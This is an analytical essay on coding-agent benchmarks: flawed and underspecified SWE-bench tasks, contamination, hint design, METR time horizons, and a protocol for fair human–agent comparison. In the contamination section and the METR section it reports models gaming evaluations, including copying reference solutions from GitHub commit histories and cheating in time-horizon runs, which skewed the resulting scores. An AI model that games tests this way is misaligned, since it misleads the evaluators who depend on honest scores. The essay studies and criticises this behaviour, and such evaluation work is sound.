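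Among developers who adopted Claude Code in its first three weeks, the gain in commits fell and then levelled off under two successive models, then rose sharply when Claude Opus 4.5 appeared in November 2025. Demirer and colleagues conclude that better models, rather than practice, caused most of the later increase. They expect the gap between code and finished software to narrow as agents take over later stages of development. Interactive agents raised releases by twice as much as autocomplete did, which is some evidence for that.

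## What happens when a benchmark task says too little or too much?

Much of the evidence on coding agents comes from benchmarks built from old pull requests, where an agent's score depends on how well each task description matches the hidden tests. One task in SWE-bench Pro shows both how a description can say too little and how it can say too much. Ansible is an open-source tool that configures servers by running other programs and reading their output, so it needs that output in a predictable language and character encoding. The operating system controls both through a setting called the locale. The task asks for a function that picks a suitable locale from those installed on a machine.

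Ansible's programmers named the function `get_best_parsable_locale` and put it in a new file. The project's tests, in *test_locale.py*, import the function by that name from that file. If the description doesn't give the name, an agent has to guess or remember it to pass. A correct function called `choose_locale` would fail every test, because the import error stops the run before any test checks what the function does.

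A very full description, by contrast, leaves the agent little to work out. *Between Spoilers and Guesswork* (2026), an IBM study of the hints that benchmark builders add to tasks, prints part of such a description for this function. A language model wrote it from the reference solution, in the style of SWE-bench Pro's human-written requirements. It gives the command to run (`locale -a`), the locales to prefer and the exception to raise. A version that gives only the function's name, file and arguments is one thirteenth as long.

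### OpenAI's two recommendations

SWE-bench (2023) took its tasks from resolved issues in 12 open-source Python projects. Some task descriptions were unclear, and some tests rejected correct fixes. In 2024 OpenAI had three engineers review each of 1,699 tasks and kept 500 of them as SWE-bench Verified, which became a standard measure for new models.

OpenAI dropped the benchmark SWE-bench Verified in February 2026. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and the company wanted to know whether the models or the tasks were causing the remaining failures. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of the 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and the audit found serious flaws in 59.4% of the tasks.

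In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests enforced details of one particular implementation. For example, one task asks for better use of type hints in the Python checking tool pylint, and its tests import a function, `get_annotation`, that the description never mentions. In another 18.8%, the tests checked behaviour that the description left out. One task from the mathematics library SymPy is based on a pull request that fixed three bugs. The tests cover all three, but the description covers only one. Another 5.1% had various other faults.

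The 59.4% applies only to tasks that were hard for o3. It amounts to 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the benchmark, and the true share could be higher because the audit did not cover the other 362 tasks. If no one could pass those 82 tasks from their descriptions alone, the highest legitimate score would be 83.6%, and the best models were already within three points of that.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as the replacement. Scale AI had built it from larger code changes, and human writers had added requirements and interfaces to each issue. In July 2026 OpenAI withdrew that recommendation too. Leading models' scores on the 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken.

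For this second audit, an automated filter checked the descriptions, the tests and the models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks. OpenAI then reviewed those tasks in two ways. In the first, agents based on Codex examined each task several times, with access to the codebase to help them tell real gaps from those that nearby code would fill. A researcher made the final judgement and counted 200 broken tasks (27.4%). Separately, five engineers reviewed each task and counted 249 (34.1%). Both counts leave out any broken tasks the filter missed.

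OpenAI sorted the flaws into four categories:

| Flaw | What goes wrong | Likely effect on scores |
|---|---|---|
| Overly strict tests | The tests enforce implementation details that the description omits | Correct solutions fail |
| Underspecified description | The tests enforce requirements that a solver could not reasonably infer | Correct solutions fail |
| Low-coverage tests | The tests check only part of the requested feature | Incomplete solutions pass |
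| Misleading description | The description points to the wrong behaviour or contradicts the tests | Solutions that follow it fail |

One benchmark task comes from Open Library, an online book catalogue. Its description shows one space before a vertical bar in a table of contents, but the hidden tests require two, so an agent that follows the description exactly fails.

The top model's score of 80.3% means it passed about 587 tasks. If 200 tasks are broken, only 531 are sound, so the model must have passed at least 56 broken ones. Some of these passes happened because the tests check too little. In other cases, the model may have guessed the missing detail or already known it.

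### Answers the model has already seen

As with the rebuilt open-source programs, a model may have seen the reference solution in training (contamination). OpenAI noticed this when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks in SWE-bench Verified that the company considered almost impossible. One of them, from the web framework Django, depends on a new parameter named `edit_only`, which the task description does not explicitly require. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the detail that Django had added the parameter in about version 4.1.

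OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models about every task, varying its approach over 15 turns. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash all reproduced either the original fix or exact details of the description for some tasks. Gemini did so for one Django task when given only its identification number. GPT-5 could see the answers and might have leaked them in its questions, so OpenAI had another model check the most serious cases for leaks. The questioning showed that all three models had seen some tasks, but it did not measure how many points this added to their scores.

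Contamination makes underspecified tasks especially misleading. A model that has seen the Ansible code knows what to call the function, while an equally capable model that hasn't seen it must guess, so the task measures memory. OpenAI found evidence that models do better on tasks they have seen because they know details the task leaves out.

An agent can also look up the answer during the test. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the analytics firm Artificial Analysis had already replaced SWE-bench Pro with DeepSWE in its coding index in mid-June, because some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026), which presents a repaired version of the benchmark, reports that one leading model copied reference solutions from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. With access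 to the site blocked, the model solved only 237 of those tasks. Blocking the internet doesn't remove what a model learned in training, and the public fixes in SWE-bench Pro are older than the models now tested on it.

### How often do tests reject correct work?

Expert audits are expensive, and OpenAI's covered only tasks that looked suspicious. In *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, Aggarwal and Hu (2026) automated the search and applied it to every public task in both benchmarks. They call a test "overspecified" if it enforces a detail that the description leaves open. Such a test makes the task underspecified, whereas an overspecified description gives away part of the solution.

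One example is a date field in Django that crashes when someone submits an enormous year. The only request in the issue is that it stop crashing, but the test requires it to return exactly "0-0-0". A programmer who reasonably returned the submitted values instead, as the field already does for other invalid dates, would fail the test.

Aggarwal and Hu gave two models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, each task's description and tests. They asked each model to imagine competent developers writing correct fixes without seeing the tests, and to judge whether every such fix would pass. Each model then scored the task from 1 (the tests check what the description specifies) to 4 (the tests check how the original author wrote the fix). The method flagged a task if both models scored it at least 3. On 206 tasks with known answers, it flagged 89% of the faulty tasks and 4% of the sound ones.

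Across the full benchmarks, it flagged 23% of SWE-bench Verified and 35% of the public tasks in SWE-bench Pro. The SWE-bench Pro figure is less certain because Aggarwal and Hu had no tasks from that benchmark that they knew to be sound, so they could not measure false alarms there. The judges also could not see the codebase, which might have settled some details that the descriptions left open.

The 30 best submissions to SWE-bench Verified solved on average 31% of the flagged tasks and 88% of the rest. Flagged tasks might be harder, so Aggarwal and Hu checked whether the failed solutions were wrong. They had Opus 5.5 loosen the tests of the flagged tasks, but only where the description left a choice open. The loosened tests still had to reject the unfixed code and accept the reference solution. Aggarwal and Hu used these tests to regrade 2,186 solutions that had failed the original tests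 for the new behaviour without breaking anything else, and 61% passed.

Loosening any test lets more solutions through, whether or not the original was unfair. For comparison, Aggarwal and Hu forced the model to loosen one requirement in each of 79 tasks that neither judge had flagged. After this change, 29% of the failed solutions to those tasks passed, most of them on five tasks. When Opus 5.5 was not given the judges' findings and could decline to make changes, it left all 79 tasks unchanged. In the same setup, 49% of the failed solutions to flagged tasks still passed.

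If every regraded success counted, each of the 30 submissions would gain between 33 and 60 of the 500 tasks, and 28 would change rank. These are upper limits because a loosened test can accept wrong work, as one for pylint did when it allowed any absolute path containing the tool's name. Opus 5.5 was also one of the two judges, so its edits partly reflect its earlier judgments. Still, the difference between 61% and 29% suggests that the original tests rejected many correct solutions.

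### Tasks written from scratch

Tests from an old pull request fit one solution, so one remedy is to write new tasks and new tests. DeepSWE's 113 tasks and their tests are all new, and the tests are intended to accept any implementation of the requested behaviour. Even so, *TESTJACK* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) concludes that 29 of the task descriptions, or 25.7%, are underspecified.

TestJack, an automated auditor, writes additional tests from a task's description, keeps those that the reference solution passes, and runs them on agents' solutions that have already passed the official tests. Sometimes these solutions fail a test of a requirement that the description never states. If more than half of the models usually miss that requirement, TestJack attributes the failure to the description, and otherwise to the solution.

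One of the 29 tasks concerns a scrolling log in Textual, a toolkit for building text interfaces. It requires a flag that shows whether the log is "following" its newest entries, but doesn't specify the flag's value when automatic scrolling is off. The reference solution sets it to false in that case. All 30 audited solutions set it to true if the view is at the end of the log, which is just as reasonable.

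DeepSWE's official tests don't check this case, so none of the 30 solutions lost credit for it. The 25.7% is therefore the share of tasks with ambiguous descriptions, not the share of unfair grades. TestJack's rule can also lead to blaming the description for a mistake that most models share. In the rate-limiter exercise, for example, five of six programs accepted a negative cost, which is a defect regardless of the description.

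TestJack found more evidence of the opposite problem. Of 4,487 solutions that had passed the official tests of five benchmarks, 34.4% violated a requirement that the description stated or that most models had inferred. The share was 43.5% on DeepSWE, even though its tests were written specifically for the benchmark. One task in SWE-bench Pro asks the music server Navidrome to store the paths of album images in a new database column. GPT-5.6 Sol's solution never created the column but passed because the only graded test checks that a folder scan finds the file `cover.jpg`.

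Rejecting all such solutions would lower the overall success rate from 50.6% to 33.2%. GPT-5.5 wrote the extra tests and decided which were fair, so the 33.2% figure depends on its judgement, although the reference solution passes all of these tests.

### Which names should a hint reveal?

*Between Spoilers and Guesswork* separates two choices that benchmark builders usually make together when they add hints: which of the solution's names to reveal, and how much to say about each.

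For the choice of names, the study proposes a rule called DefUse. It compares the project before and after the original change and lists the names that the change introduced, such as functions, classes and files. It then keeps only those that connect the new code to the new tests:

`(defined in the code and used in the tests) or (defined in the tests and used in the code)`

`get_best_parsable_locale` qualifies because the code defines it and the tests import it. A small helper function that only the solution calls would not qualify.

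The rule requires a task to reveal these names because the original author chose them freely and the tests then treat them as fixed, so an agent's otherwise correct code could fail only because it used a different name. The rule doesn't require revealing any others, because a name that never passes between the code and the tests can't affect the result. The agent can change such a name or do without it, and disclosing it would only expose the author's design.

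Listing names in the task is not always necessary, since the issue or the project's conventions may already make a name obvious. It is sufficient only to prevent failures caused by names. Tests also require specific values, wording and order, so an agent could not have learned from a list of names to return "0-0-0" or to print two spaces.

On 131 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, DefUse revealed an average of 1.2 names per task, while the study's imitation of the benchmark's own method revealed 17.2. Given only the declarations of these names, GPT-5.6 Luna solved 91 tasks under DefUse and 95 under the broader method. DeepSeek V4 Flash solved 17 and 29, and MiniMax M2.5 solved 20 and 29. If the sufficiency argument is right, the extra names fixed no naming failures, so the two weaker models probably did better because they could see how the original author had organised the solution.

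Luna's gain of four tasks is well within the range of chance. In the study's two sets of runs on these 131 tasks without hints, Luna solved 77 in one and 85 in the other.

### How much should a hint say about each name?

The study recommends what it calls a Declaration, which gives a piece of code's name, its kind, the file it belongs in and, for a function, its arguments. This is roughly what a colleague could learn from the function's first line alone.

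Richer hints add two descriptions of each item. One is a single sentence about what it is, and the other is a short paragraph about its behaviour, its edge cases and any constraints that the tests imply. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote both after reading the reference solution. The study tried different combinations with DeepSeek V4 Flash on 68 SWE-bench Pro tasks, always using the names that DefUse selected:

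| Information in the hint | Tasks solved | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7 | 10.3% |
| Names | 15 | 22.1% |
| Names and kinds | 14 | 20.6% |
| Declarations | 20 | 29.4% |
| Names and descriptions | 29 | 42.6% |
| Declarations and descriptions | 49 | 72.1% |
| "Oracle hint" | 60 | 88.2% |

The study never defines the oracle hint. The 88.2% result with the hint suggests that the model can solve most of these tasks if it gets enough information, but we can't conclude much more without knowing what the hint contained.

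The study treats the rise from 29.4% to 72.1% as a gain achieved by giving away part of the solution. That may be partly right, but the size of the gain is doubtful. In another of its experiments, the same model got declarations and both kinds of description for the same 68 tasks, in a different layout, and solved only 27.9%. The researchers warn against comparing the two layouts directly. Luna solved 39 tasks with descriptions in that layout, 50 with declarations alone and 38 with no hint. Layout can matter a good deal, as Khatib and colleagues found when they removed the section headers from bug reports, but random variation may also explain some of these differences.

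Because of budget limits, the researchers ran each model only once per task in each condition, and the recorded runs represent about $2,300 of model usage. The task groups were also small, with as few as 14 tasks from one benchmark. Declarations raised all three models' scores on SWE-bench Pro, and DeepSeek solved 10 of 29 Java tasks with them, up from 5. Declarations made little difference on the other three benchmarks. DeepSeek solved 11 of 26 SWE-rebench tasks without hints and between 2 and 9 with declarations.

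To find out which parts of a hint give away the solution, the researchers had Luna rate each part from 0 to 3 on necessity (how hard the information would be to work out without the solution) and disclosure (how much of the solution's content it revealed). Names averaged 1.88 for necessity and zero for disclosure, while the longer descriptions averaged 1.82 and 1.81.

The zero for names is true almost by definition, because the judge was told not to count a name, a location or the way to call a function as disclosure. The judge was also one of the models under test. When it rated the same item three times, all three ratings agreed for 94% of function signatures but only about 41% of descriptions.

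The longer descriptions scored nearly as high on necessity as the names, so by the judge's ratings they contain a lot that an agent could not have worked out. They also contain much of the solution. The same paragraph can therefore remove guesswork and give away the answer, and leaving it out makes the agent solve more of the problem itself but also guess at details it cannot work out.

### Why a higher score is ambiguous

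Dan and colleagues use a different rule to repair SWE-bench Pro. A description must state any behaviour that the reference solution adds and a hidden test checks, but not how the solution achieves it. If a test checks which exception the Ansible function raises, their description would name the exception, but a Declaration would not. Both would normally leave out the command `locale -a`.

Dan and colleagues repaired or discarded 480 of the 731 tasks, which left 642. In 119 of the repaired tasks, the main fix was for a requirement that the tests enforced but the description never stated. One of these tasks requires the security scanner vuls to list the applications installed on a Mac. The agents reported `Sample.app`, but the test expected `Sample`. None of the five systems that Dan and colleagues tried solved the original version, but all five solved it after they added the missing rule to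 the description.

In another 18 tasks, they fixed descriptions that revealed too much of the solution. One had named the function and the block within it that the agent should change. The new version specifies only the kind of error the program must report.

After engineers edited a description to fix a confirmed flaw, another engineer who had seen neither the original task nor the reference solution wrote code from the new text. Dan and colleagues kept the edit only if that code passed the hidden tests. Passing is good evidence that the description has enough detail, but it can't rule out too much detail, because an engineer following complete step-by-step instructions would also pass.

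On the repaired benchmark, Claude Opus 5 solves 99.4% of the tasks, and the weakest of the 11 systems solves 87.2%. Fairer tests and clearer descriptions account for part of the rise from earlier scores. Better models and memorised fixes may also have contributed, but the total rise isn't enough to work out how much each factor added.

Hints raise the same difficulty on a smaller scale. Suppose an agent solves 10 of 100 tasks, and 70 after the builders add hints. The 60-point rise has two possible explanations. Perhaps the agent's code for the 60 newly solved tasks already worked except for the function names, in which case the old score was unfair. Or perhaps the agent had no idea how to approach those tasks until the hints explained it, in which case the new score overstates its ability.

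Telling the two apart requires examining the solutions that failed before the hint, as Aggarwal and Hu did by regrading them with looser tests. The IBM study did not do this. DeepSeek solved 29 more tasks with descriptions than with declarations alone, and nobody has checked whether its failed solutions to those tasks already did what the issue asked.

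## How can human and AI programmers be compared on equal terms?

An agent's score depends on how much its task description reveals. A comparison with human programmers also depends on what description and tools they had, how well they knew the code and what reason they had to hurry. METR's time horizon is the best-known comparison of this kind, and METR tried to treat humans and agents alike.

### How METR builds a time horizon

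For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), Kwa, West and colleagues collected about 170 tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest, such as picking the shell script out of four file names, take a person a few seconds. In a longer one, the solver has to write a Python script that converts data from one format to another, and work out the rules from example files. That takes a person about 56 minutes.

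The researchers then timed people on the tasks. For the longer tasks, they mostly used outside professionals with an average of about five years' relevant experience, who earned bonuses for finishing and for beating others' times. They worked in the same computing environment as the agents, and METR recorded their screens and barred AI tools. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts. If one person takes one hour and another takes four, the length is two hours.

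Finally, they fitted a curve for each model:

`probability of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × (ln h − ln t)))`

Here *t* is the human time for the task, *h* is the model's horizon, and *β* sets how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the probability of success is 50%. In the paper, the horizon at 80% reliability was about five times shorter than at 50%, which implies a *β* of about 0.86. A model with a five-hour horizon should then succeed on 80% of attempts at one-hour tasks and 20% of attempts at 25-hour tasks.

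These are averages over tasks that differ a lot. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was 2 hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, the model always solved about a third, never solved another third and sometimes solved the rest.

### The ceiling on the measure

In February 2026, METR estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, did not take the 12 hours literally in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), because METR's task suite has few very long tasks and the human times for them are more often guesses. METR (2026) had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more. As Understanding AI explains, the method needs tasks that a model fails as well as tasks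 it solves, and Opus 4.6 was solving some of the hardest ones. Since May, METR's page has carried the warning that "Measurements above 16 hrs are unreliable with our current task suite."

METR's June 2026 estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol show how unreliable the time horizon is near that ceiling. The model cheated in some attempts, and the estimate depends on how METR counts them. Counting them as failures, which is METR's usual rule, gives a horizon of 11.3 hours (interval 5 to 40). Counting them as successes gives over 270 hours, and discarding them gives 71 hours (interval 13 to 11,400). METR (2026) considers none of these a robust measurement.

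METR updated the measure in November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the new version has much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. In one of these tasks, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful. The full title of Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) adds that the capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

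The human side of the measurement is uncertain too. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that taking failed human attempts into account raises the horizons by 28% to 47%. The people who gave up would presumably have needed longer than those who finished. An error as large as the usual spread between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling rate hardly changed, which makes the trend more trustworthy than any single figure. METR (2026) also corrected a modelling mistake in March, which cut recent models' horizons by up to 20%.

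The time a task takes a human is also an uneven measure of its difficulty for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks that take humans 2 minutes and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for models, while difficulty rises steadily outside that range. Going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier for AI than going from 30-minute to five-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases.

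### What context is worth

METR times people who have the right skills but don't know the project. To see how much knowing the project matters, Kwa and colleagues took five issues from METR's own private code, which no model could have seen in training. Outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to resolve them as the code's maintainers did. The results of three models from 2024 were consistent with the contractors' times but worse than the maintainers' times would predict.

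By that conversion, an 11.3-hour horizon corresponds to between 38 minutes and 2 hours 16 minutes of a maintainer's work. Five issues are too few for a reliable conversion, and the ratio could be quite different for current models. But it may help explain why maintainers were slower with AI in METR's first trial. The paper puts the horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which many of them used, at 59 minutes. That converts to 3 to 12 minutes of a maintainer's time, and some of their issues took up to two hours.

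Kwa and colleagues define context as information that experienced employees use but that is missing from the task description and that most outside experts wouldn't have. Some of this is unwritten specification, which a longer description could include. The rest is fluency with the code, which is hard to convey in a description. The experiment doesn't show how many of the extra hours are due to each, so we can't tell from it how much of a contractor's disadvantage a better specification would remove.

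METR itself recommends thinking of a two-hour task as two hours' work for a new hire or a freelancer.

### Does the horizon mix design with coding?

The LessWrong commenter who got "weeks of coding" out of Claude objected that METR's tasks measure architecture as well as coding. This is partly right, but missing requirements should explain few of the failures, because the tasks state clearly what counts as success and people have completed every one of them from the instructions given.

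The solver still has to design the solution. In one eight-hour task, the solver must write custom code for a graphics processor so that a program for testing trading strategies runs 30 times faster. The instructions give the goal and the general method but not how to divide up the computation. People doing the task make those design decisions too, and the time they spend on them counts toward the task's length. So the horizon is a fair comparison of the whole job, but it doesn't show what an agent can do with a finished plan.

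To find out how long a task takes people once they have the plan, METR would have to give them the plan too and time them again. Suppose a task takes five hours, including two hours of design. An agent that completes it using someone else's design has done a three-hour task, and calling it a five-hour task credits the agent with the planner's work.

A plan can also change how long a task is. METR counts only coherent units of work that nobody can trivially split, so a thousand separate one-hour maths problems count as a thousand one-hour tasks. By the same rule, a to-do list turns one long task into many short ones, and an agent's success on the items is little evidence of whether it could have divided the task itself.

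Ordinary work is usually less tidy than METR's tasks. Kwa and colleagues scored the longer tasks for 16 kinds of "messiness", including poor specification and unclear feedback. The average score was 3.2, while writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. For tasks of the same length, each extra point lowered the models' success rate by about 8 percentage points. Models improved about as fast on messy tasks as on tidy ones, so messiness seems to shorten the time horizon without slowing its growth.

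Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that the gap is now very large. At 80% reliability, Naam's estimates of horizons on METR's measure are 33 times as long as the one OpenAI reported for work inside the company, and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam extrapolated those estimates from the models' general benchmark scores, which may account for part of the gap. Company staff would also finish tasks faster because they know their own projects well, just as maintainers are faster than contractors, and this would shorten the companies' figures.

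### Passing tests and satisfying a maintainer

METR uses the same automatic scoring for its agents and its human testers. But comparing an agent's test results with a human's accepted pull request applies two different standards. The human's hours usually include documentation, new tests and changes that reviewers asked for, while the agent's hours stop when the tests pass.

METR has repeatedly compared scoring agents' work by algorithm with judging it as a whole. In 2025 it found that agents did substantially worse when it judged their work as a whole. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026), a short summary of METR's work, reports that maintainers rejected half of the agents' pull requests that had passed SWE-bench's tests, citing code quality and broken conventions.

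If that rate held generally, a benchmark score of 80% would mean that maintainers would accept about 40% of the agent's solutions as they stand. The rejected half of the passing solutions would still be useful, because fixing a style violation takes much less time than writing the change. Maintainers also reject some human work that passes all the tests, so the comparison needs the rejection rate for human patches too, from reviewers who don't know whether a person or an agent wrote each patch.

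Human programmers also write patches that pass tests but are not correct. *Patch Correctness in Automated Program Repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) draws on earlier research in which novice programmers' patches passed the visible tests but failed independent ones. The paper calls a patch "plausible" if it passes a particular set of tests, and "correct" only if it does what the requirement asks. A strict reviewer can also wrongly reject a correct patch because it differs from the original developer's version. Of 177 patches that one study judged correct, 45 differed from that version, and some changed a different part of the program.

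### Fixing the coder and comparing the planners

METR's tasks combine planning with coding. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) separates them for AI research, where planning means choosing experiments and interpreting their results. In each of eight tasks, a "Researcher" describes an experiment in general terms. A "Coder", which is always Claude Opus 4.8, writes and runs the code and reports back. The Researcher can be a person or a model, and the Coder isn't told which. Each Researcher gets 40 hours of computing on one H100 processor and 120 hours of elapsed time.

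The researchers compare how much computing each side needs to reach the same result. If an expert needs 40 hours to reach a given score and a model needs 20, the model's multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3, with an interval from 1.15 to 4.37.

Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 people with relevant research experience and paid them to study the field for 4 to 16 hours before attempting the tasks. The baseline for each task was the best of at least two human attempts, while each model's result was an average over six runs, which favours the humans. The humans had an AI to write their code but couldn't use AI to design experiments or interpret results.

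The budgets were equal in computing but very unequal in money. An average run cost $282 for Opus 5.5 and $9,123 for an expert. Spending more on a model may also improve its results. When the researchers made Opus 5.0 think longer between experiments, its cost rose by 53% and its multiplier by 38%, although the uncertainty interval for that gain includes zero.

They also tested how much the result depends on a clear measure of success. On four tasks, they hid the scoring method and the validation data, so the models had to guess what the score rewarded. The multiplier of Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With only four tasks, the drop could be chance, and the comparison is unfair to the model because the experts had access to their scores. Still, the drop fits the evidence that agents depend on feedback. The tasks were also designed to be easy to check, and much real research isn't.

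Separating the roles could have handicapped the models, because a Researcher never sees the code. As a check, Opus 4.8 did both jobs itself. Its multiplier was 0.80, compared with 0.84 when it worked through the Coder.

Programming researchers could use the same design to compare planners by having people and models write plans for one fixed coding agent. To test the claim that an agent does all the rest once the plan is precise, they would need to do the reverse and have people and agents implement the same plan.

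### What a comparison has to hold equal

A mismatch in any of eight conditions can tilt a comparison, and each can tilt it either way.

| Condition | A mismatch that favours the agent | A mismatch that favours the person |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Only the agent's description includes a hint from the reference solution | Only the person can ask a colleague what an unclear request means |
| Familiarity | People are new to the code, and the model saw it in training | The person has maintained the code for years |
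| Tools | People must give up their usual editor and libraries | The agent runs in a basic harness |
| Test feedback | Only the agent can run the grading tests | Only the person gets comments before the final version |
| Attempts | The agent's best run counts | Only people's successful attempts count |
| Time | People must stop after eight hours and the agent continues | The agent reaches a limit on steps or tokens early |
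| Money | Nobody charges the agent for the specification it needs | The person's budget is many times the agent's |
| Acceptance | Passing tests is enough for the agent, but people need a reviewer's approval | The tests require choices that the original human author happened to make |

Differences in information and test feedback can determine the result of a comparison. When *SWE-CHAIN* added expectations and constraints to a problem statement, the agents stopped breaking most of the older tests. If an evaluator gave an agent the fuller text but timed people who had only the problem statement, the effect of the extra information would look like a difference in skill.

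The number of attempts has a similar effect. An agent that succeeds 30% of the time will succeed at least once in five attempts 83% of the time. This helps only if somebody can tell which attempt worked, so a benchmark that counts the best run should also count the work of checking the runs. METR's human baseline has the opposite problem, because it can make people look too reliable. For the main set of longer tasks, only 286 of about 460 human attempts produced a usable success. METR excluded some of the others for reasons such as forbidden AI use, but people clearly fail many of these tasks too, and a model at its 50% horizon may not be much less reliable than they are.

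The time limits also differed. According to a review on emptysqua.re, people in the original study ran out of time after eight hours, while the models had no time limit and a generous token limit. METR's page now describes a limit on both time and tokens. A cap on human hours matters most for long tasks, which determine the horizons of the newest models.

Tools are hard to equalise because neither human programmers nor AI agents have an obvious default setup. Kwa and colleagues spent two to three weeks of engineering time adapting the harness to o1 and the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but little on the other models. They regard the results as a reasonable lower bound. A person usually has years of practice in a familiar setup, and loses some of that advantage in a test environment.

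Simply giving the agent and the human the same budget isn't a fair comparison, because low cost is one of the agent's main advantages. Kwa and colleagues found that over 80% of the agents' successful runs cost less than a tenth of what a person would have cost at $143.61 an hour. That figure leaves out failed runs, so the agents' cost per finished task is higher. A good report would give the agent's result at its normal cost and, if possible, also at the human's budget.

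### Should the people use AI too?

METR's baseline has the practical advantage of staying stable over time, because the people work without AI. If they could use it, their times would shrink with every new model. A task that took five hours one year could take two the next, so time horizons from different years would no longer be comparable. The human baseline would also partly measure the kind of system it is used to evaluate.

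But an employer in 2026 usually chooses between an agent that works alone and a programmer who uses one. METR also found in its second trial that many developers no longer want to work without AI. A test that bans AI will increasingly recruit people who are unusual or out of practice at coding without it, which could distort the baseline.

It would be best to measure the person alone, the person with an agent, and the agent alone. Comparing the person alone with the agent alone gives a stable measure of the agent's progress. Comparing the person alone with the assisted person shows how much the agent helps. Comparing the agent alone with the assisted person shows what the person still contributes, which matters most for the claim about precise plans. If the assisted person does no better than the agent once both have the same plan, the person's contribution must have been in the plan.

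The evaluators would also have to name the model and harness the AI-assisted people used, since the available tools change every few months. TasteVal is already a mixed case, because its experts made their decisions without AI help but relied on an AI for all their code.

### A protocol and what it would cost

A fair comparison of people and coding agents could work like this:

1. Write each task at several specification levels, such as an issue report, the full expected behaviour with constraints, and a finished plan. Run people and agents at every level.
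2. Publish everything added to the original description, who added it and when. It matters whether the writer had seen the reference solution, and whether models had already failed the task.
3. Time the people who write the specification and check the result, and charge those hours to whichever side needed them.
4. Give each person a task at only one level, since nobody can forget a plan after reading it, and rotate the levels across people.
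5. Fix the number of attempts, the limits and the standard of acceptance in advance, and count the failures on both sides.
6. Have reviewers who don't know the author judge any solution that fails a test for a reason the description left open.

The result is one curve for people and one for agents, each showing how performance changes as the specification becomes more detailed. If people do nearly as well with the issue report as with the plan, while agents do much better with the plan, the extra detail mostly benefits the agents. The time spent writing it would then count toward the agents' total time.

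The date in step 2 matters because someone who writes a hint after watching models fail tunes it to the models' weaknesses. A hint written by one of the tested models may also suit how that model works.

For step 6, the five-part profile of Wu, Feng and colleagues gives reviewers something definite to record about each judgement. Consider the rate-limiter test that sends a request costing 6 to a bucket that holds 5 and expects the answer "never retry":

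- **Test provenance and exposure:** who wrote the test, and whether the solver could see it or its result while working.
- **Behavioural scope:** what it checks. This test covers oversized requests and leaves out negative costs.
- **Oracle basis and dependence:** where the expected answer comes from. If it comes from the written rule, it binds every solver, and if it comes only from the original code, it may be one programmer's taste.
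- **Execution integrity:** whether the test actually ran. In one older repair system, the patched program helped to judge its own tests.
- **Label adjudication:** who decided, by what rule, that a solution returning an ordinary error is right or wrong.

Wu, Feng and colleagues based the profile on 33 studies of program repair. Their main distinction is between tests that a solver can use while working and tests that evaluators hold back for the final judgement. They would also keep an "uncertain" label rather than force a verdict, and report both how many faults a stricter test finds and how many valid solutions it rejects. They haven't measured whether two reviewers would fill in the profile the same way, or how long it would take.

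The whole protocol would be expensive. Thirty tasks of five hours each, at three levels with three people per level, make 270 attempts and 1,350 hours. At $100 an hour, that is $135,000. Adding a group of people who use AI could nearly double that. If agents made six attempts at each task and level, there would be 1,080 solutions in total, and reviewing each for half an hour would add $54,000. Kwa and colleagues drew on more than 800 human attempts lasting 2,529 hours in total, which would cost about $253,000 at the same rate. An organisation like METR could therefore afford the protocol, although three people per task and level would still give noisy results.

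Part of this cost is fixed, because the human times can be reused for many models as long as the models haven't seen the tasks. Publishing the added descriptions could reveal the tasks. Jaffe and Sherburn withhold their tasks for this reason, and METR shares few of its own. One solution is to let an outside auditor read the additions immediately and to publish them when the task is retired. The protocol also doesn't scale to long projects. Nine human attempts at one program that takes 2 to 17 weeks would cost $72,000 to $612,000.

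### What gotree costs when somebody has to specify it

In MirrorCode, Opus 4.7 rebuilt the program gotree almost perfectly for $251, and Epoch AI guessed that an engineer would need 2 to 17 weeks. At an assumed $100 an hour and 40 hours a week, the engineer would cost $8,000 to $68,000, or about 32 to 271 times as much as Opus 4.7.

This comparison charges nothing for the specification, because the agent had a working copy of gotree to query. Somebody had already decided how each of its 40 or so commands should behave. Suppose there were no original, and both sides first had to pay for four weeks of specification, at $16,000:

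| Assumption | Person | Agent | Person's cost ÷ agent's cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free specification | $8,000 to $68,000 | $251 | 32 to 271 |
| Free specification, but only one agent run in four succeeds | $8,000 to $68,000 | $1,004 | 8 to 68 |
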